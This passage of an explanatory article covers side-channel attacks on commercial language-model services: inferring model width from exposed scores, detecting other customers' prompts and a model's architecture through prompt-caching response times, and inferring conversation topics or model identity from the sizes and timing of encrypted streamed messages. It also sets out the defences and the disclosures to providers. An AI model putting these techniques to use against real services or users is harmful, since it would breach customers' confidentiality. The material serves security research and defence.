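| Let customers ban tokens but not adjust scores | Finer steering | As above |
| Forbid adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same request | Uses that need both | The same facts, at about ten times the price |
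| Add random noise to the scores | Accuracy | Less as the noise increases |
| Limit adjusted requests for each prompt | Some heavy but legitimate use | The width, if someone spreads requests over many accounts |
| Add false dimensions to the model | Very little, since its predictions barely change | A misleading width |

To enforce the limit on requests against someone with many accounts, the developer would have to track requests across all its customers, which would create another sensitive database. Adding false dimensions seems to be the defence that affects customers least. The team made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768 by adding noise that hardly affected its answers. But researchers who measure a model for legitimate reasons would also get the wrong width.

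Finlayson and colleagues think developers should consider leaving the scores visible. The set of score lists a model can produce works like a signature, because a different model, or even a slightly retrained one, produces a different set. A hospital that had tested and approved one model could use this signature to check that the supplier hadn't quietly replaced it. If the developer hides the scores to protect its design, the hospital can't make this check and has to trust the supplier.

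Even if a service shows scores for only the likeliest tokens, those scores can reveal details of an input that the user's question didn't ask about. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that many such details could be predicted better than chance from only the 20 highest scores, which a commercial service might show. A company that publishes a model's scores for a confidential file might therefore disclose something about parts of the file that the question didn't cover, although predictions that are better than chance can still often be wrong.

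### Replies that come too quickly

Response times remain visible even when a developer hides the scores. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence against timing leaks, describes how a service handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the entire prompt and produces the first token of its answer. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Longer prompts take more work to prefill, so the user waits longer for the first token.

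Prompt caching shortens this wait. The service keeps the intermediate results from a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. For example, a lawyer might ask ten questions about a 60-page contract, pasting in the contract before each one. With caching, the model can process the contract once instead of ten times. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says this can cut the time to the first token by up to 80 per cent and the cost of input by up to 90 per cent.

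When different customers share a cache, one who submits a contract and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that another customer submitted the same text recently. She must already have the text, so she can confirm a suspicion but can't read an unknown document. Still, if the contract is a draft takeover agreement, knowing that somebody is working on it could be valuable.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether 17 providers shared cached prompts between organisations in September and early October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account sent a prompt, then an account in a different organisation sent a second prompt whose first 95 per cent was identical. They compared response times for the second prompt with those for completely new prompts, taking 250 measurements of each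 kind.

A single fast reply proves little, because network delays and server load vary. Gu and colleagues therefore used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the full set of response times for repeated prompts with the full set for new ones. The test compares the share of replies in each set that had arrived by each point in time, and finds the largest gap. If 80 per cent of replies to repeated prompts had arrived within 0.4 seconds, but only 30 per cent of replies to new ones, the gap at that point would be 50 percentage points. With 250 measurements of each kind, even a gap of 30 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The team concluded that a provider was caching prompts only if the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 100 million, and they set a stricter threshold when they ran several tests.

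Timing tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI's shared cache was for a model that turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and both companies had documented this. Eight is a minimum, because the tests missed at least one cache, DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reported in its responses that it was reusing earlier work, but its response times showed no detectable difference.

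Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct another customer's prompt piece by piece. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and checking a guess adds that guess to the cache, which spoils the next measurement. Detection was also no better than chance for very short prompts. They suggested, but didn't demonstrate, that the risk may be greater for standard forms, where an outsider knows nearly all the text and has to guess only a name or a diagnosis.

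### One model's design from its response times

The same measurements revealed something about the architecture of OpenAI's search model, text-embedding-3-small, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. OpenAI had said nothing about the architecture, which could have been either of two common types.

A service can keep a decoder's intermediate results for an opening passage and reuse them however the text continues, because a decoder processes each token using only the tokens before it. An encoder processes each token using the whole text, so changing the last sentence changes the results for the first, and the service can't reuse them.

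Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small responded faster to a text that began like an earlier one but ended differently. Its output changed with the ending, so the service wasn't just returning a stored answer. If the model is a transformer, as nearly all such models are, it must be a decoder. Knowing this could save a competitor from trying the wrong design first, though it wouldn't give them a copy of the model. On the chat models they audited, each test cost less than $10.

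### Separate caches

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the search model before the study came out. OpenAI says it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations and removes cached prompts within an hour of their last use. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* also says that different organisations never share a cache, even if they send identical prompts.

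Colleagues in the same organisation may still share a cache. If a chief executive asks a model about a list of planned redundancies, an employee who has obtained the list could in principle find out that someone had just used it. A company worried about this can set up separate organisations for different departments, provided the supplier explains how its caches work. The supplier could instead give each user a separate cache. This should keep most of the speed, because strangers seldom send the same long text, but a team asking questions about one large document would have to pay to process it again for each member.

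Separate caches protect customers but don't hide the developer's architecture, since an outsider can send both texts from one account. To hide it, the developer would have to turn caching off or deliberately delay the fast replies. If OpenAI's largest savings applied, turning caching off would raise a customer's wait for the first token from 0.4 seconds to two seconds and the input bill from $1 to $10. A deliberate delay would make the customer wait just as long, but the developer would still save computing power and could pass on the saving. The delay would also prevent outsiders from using response times to check whether the developer had really separated its customers' caches. Most developers would probably not accept these drawbacks just to hide whether a search model is an encoder or a decoder.

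### Topics visible through encryption

A stranger on the same Wi-Fi network as a chatbot user can learn something about the user's conversation without an account on the service. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text of each message but not its length, because an encrypted message is normally as long as the original plus a constant. If the constant is 100 bytes, for example, a 103-byte message contains 3 characters, perhaps "Yes", and a 113-byte message contains 13, perhaps "Unfortunately".

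In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess an assistant's sentences from the lengths of the messages that carried them. They could reconstruct 27 per cent of the assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent, according to a summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other businesses, responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each message.

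Some services already sent several tokens together, which hides the length of each one. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still recognise a topic from the sizes and timing of the messages. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to tell the two kinds of conversation apart, setting aside 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

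They scored the software on a scale up to 100 per cent that combines its precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with its recall (the share of relevant conversations it flags). The paper's text reports scores above 98 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, but its results table shows 13 above that level and 17 above 97 per cent. Scores were 82 to 84 per cent for Google's three models and 71 to 78 per cent for Amazon's two. For most of the vulnerable models, the sizes alone were enough.

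An eavesdropper on a real network would face a harder problem, because hardly anyone asks about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it, the software could still find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations for 17 models, with no false alarms.

That projection goes well beyond what their data can establish. In a million ordinary conversations with 100 relevant ones among them, the software would correctly flag up to 20. But the study had at most 11,716 ordinary questions for each model. Even if the software wrongly flagged none of them, its true error rate could be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, it would also flag about 250 ordinary conversations, and only 7 per cent of all its flags would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their figures are projections and that real traffic might be harder to classify. They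 add that an eavesdropper could improve the results by collecting more examples or watching the same person repeatedly.

### Padding, batches and decoys

Three of the defences in the table below come from McDonald and Bar Or's tests, with the measured effect on GPT-4o mini. They drew the fourth from earlier research, and Microsoft suggests the last to users:

| Defence | Eavesdropper's score | Cost to customers | What remains visible |
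|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% falls to 92.9% | Slightly more data | Timing and approximate total length |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% falls to 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps | The size and timing of each group |
| Insert decoy messages | 98.1% falls to 93.3% | Two to three times the data | Patterns that the decoys don't fully cover |
| Send equal-sized messages at a fixed rate | No test in this study | Much more data and slower answers | How long the answer takes |
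| Send the whole answer at once | No test in this study | A wait for the complete answer | Total length and time |

Random padding hides the length of a single token better than the length of a long answer. If a service adds between 0 and 32 random characters to each of 400 tokens, an eavesdropper can't tell the length of any one token. But the padding over the whole answer nearly always totals between 6,000 and 6,800 characters. The eavesdropper can subtract the average total of 6,400 and estimate the length of the real text to within about 400 characters.

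Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models than on GPT-4o mini, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Grouping also adds little delay. If a model produces 50 tokens a second, groups of five arrive every tenth of a second. Larger groups don't guarantee safety, though. The attack still scored 83.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time.

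Even a score of 92.9 per cent can mean many false alarms, because their number grows quickly as the score falls. In the original tests, the attack scored 93.4 per cent against Azure's version of GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper trying to find a tenth of the rare conversations on that service would be right only 2.3 per cent of the time, with more than 40 false alarms for each correct one. That would be useless to a blackmailer, but a government might still be willing to investigate that many people to find one.

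The researchers warned providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, but other providers declined or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, says that Azure's padding reduces the danger enough that the company no longer considers it a practical risk. Microsoft was judging its own product, but the published measurements broadly support its claim for a single conversation and the methods the researchers tried.

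OpenAI adds the padding by default. Customers who trust the network between their software and OpenAI can turn it off to save data, according to OpenAI's programming documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. This is a sensible choice for a company with a private connection, but its users may not know the padding is off. Microsoft also advises people to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks, use a virtual private network (VPN), or choose a service that doesn't stream. Without streaming, if a 500-token answer took ten seconds to write, the user would see nothing until it was finished.

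### Faster services, clearer patterns

Making models faster can create new leaks. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable text arrives in bursts and surprising text comes more slowly. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that these differences in timing and size can reveal sensitive information about encrypted prompts and answers. A developer could turn speculative decoding off, but every customer would then get slower answers. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that designing systems for efficiency makes such leaks unavoidable. That seems too strong for any particular leak, since providers fixed the shared caches with little downside, but it fits streaming well.

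Encrypted traffic can also show which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Their software identified the model from message sizes and timing with 97.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7 per cent accuracy. When several AI agents worked on a task together, it could recognise the kind of task from one agent's messages alone.

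These results are weaker evidence about commercial services than the paper's title suggests. The team ran open models on its own server, which avoided much of the variation of a busy public service. It used only 60 different prompts, and the software always chose from a list of models or categories it had already seen. Rewording the prompts made the models harder to identify, though some differences remained.

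Employers might want to use similar methods to find AI tools that staff have installed without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that this is expensive and uncertain, and that inferring what a conversation is about comes uncomfortably close to reading it. Padding and decoys would hinder employers as well as eavesdroppers.

The risk to an unreleased model is less clear. A competitor couldn't train software to recognize a model it had never used. But if it monitored the traffic of a developer's employee working in a café, it might notice a pattern that matched none of the developer's public models. It would still have to rule out a new server or a change in how the developer groups tokens. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could do that.
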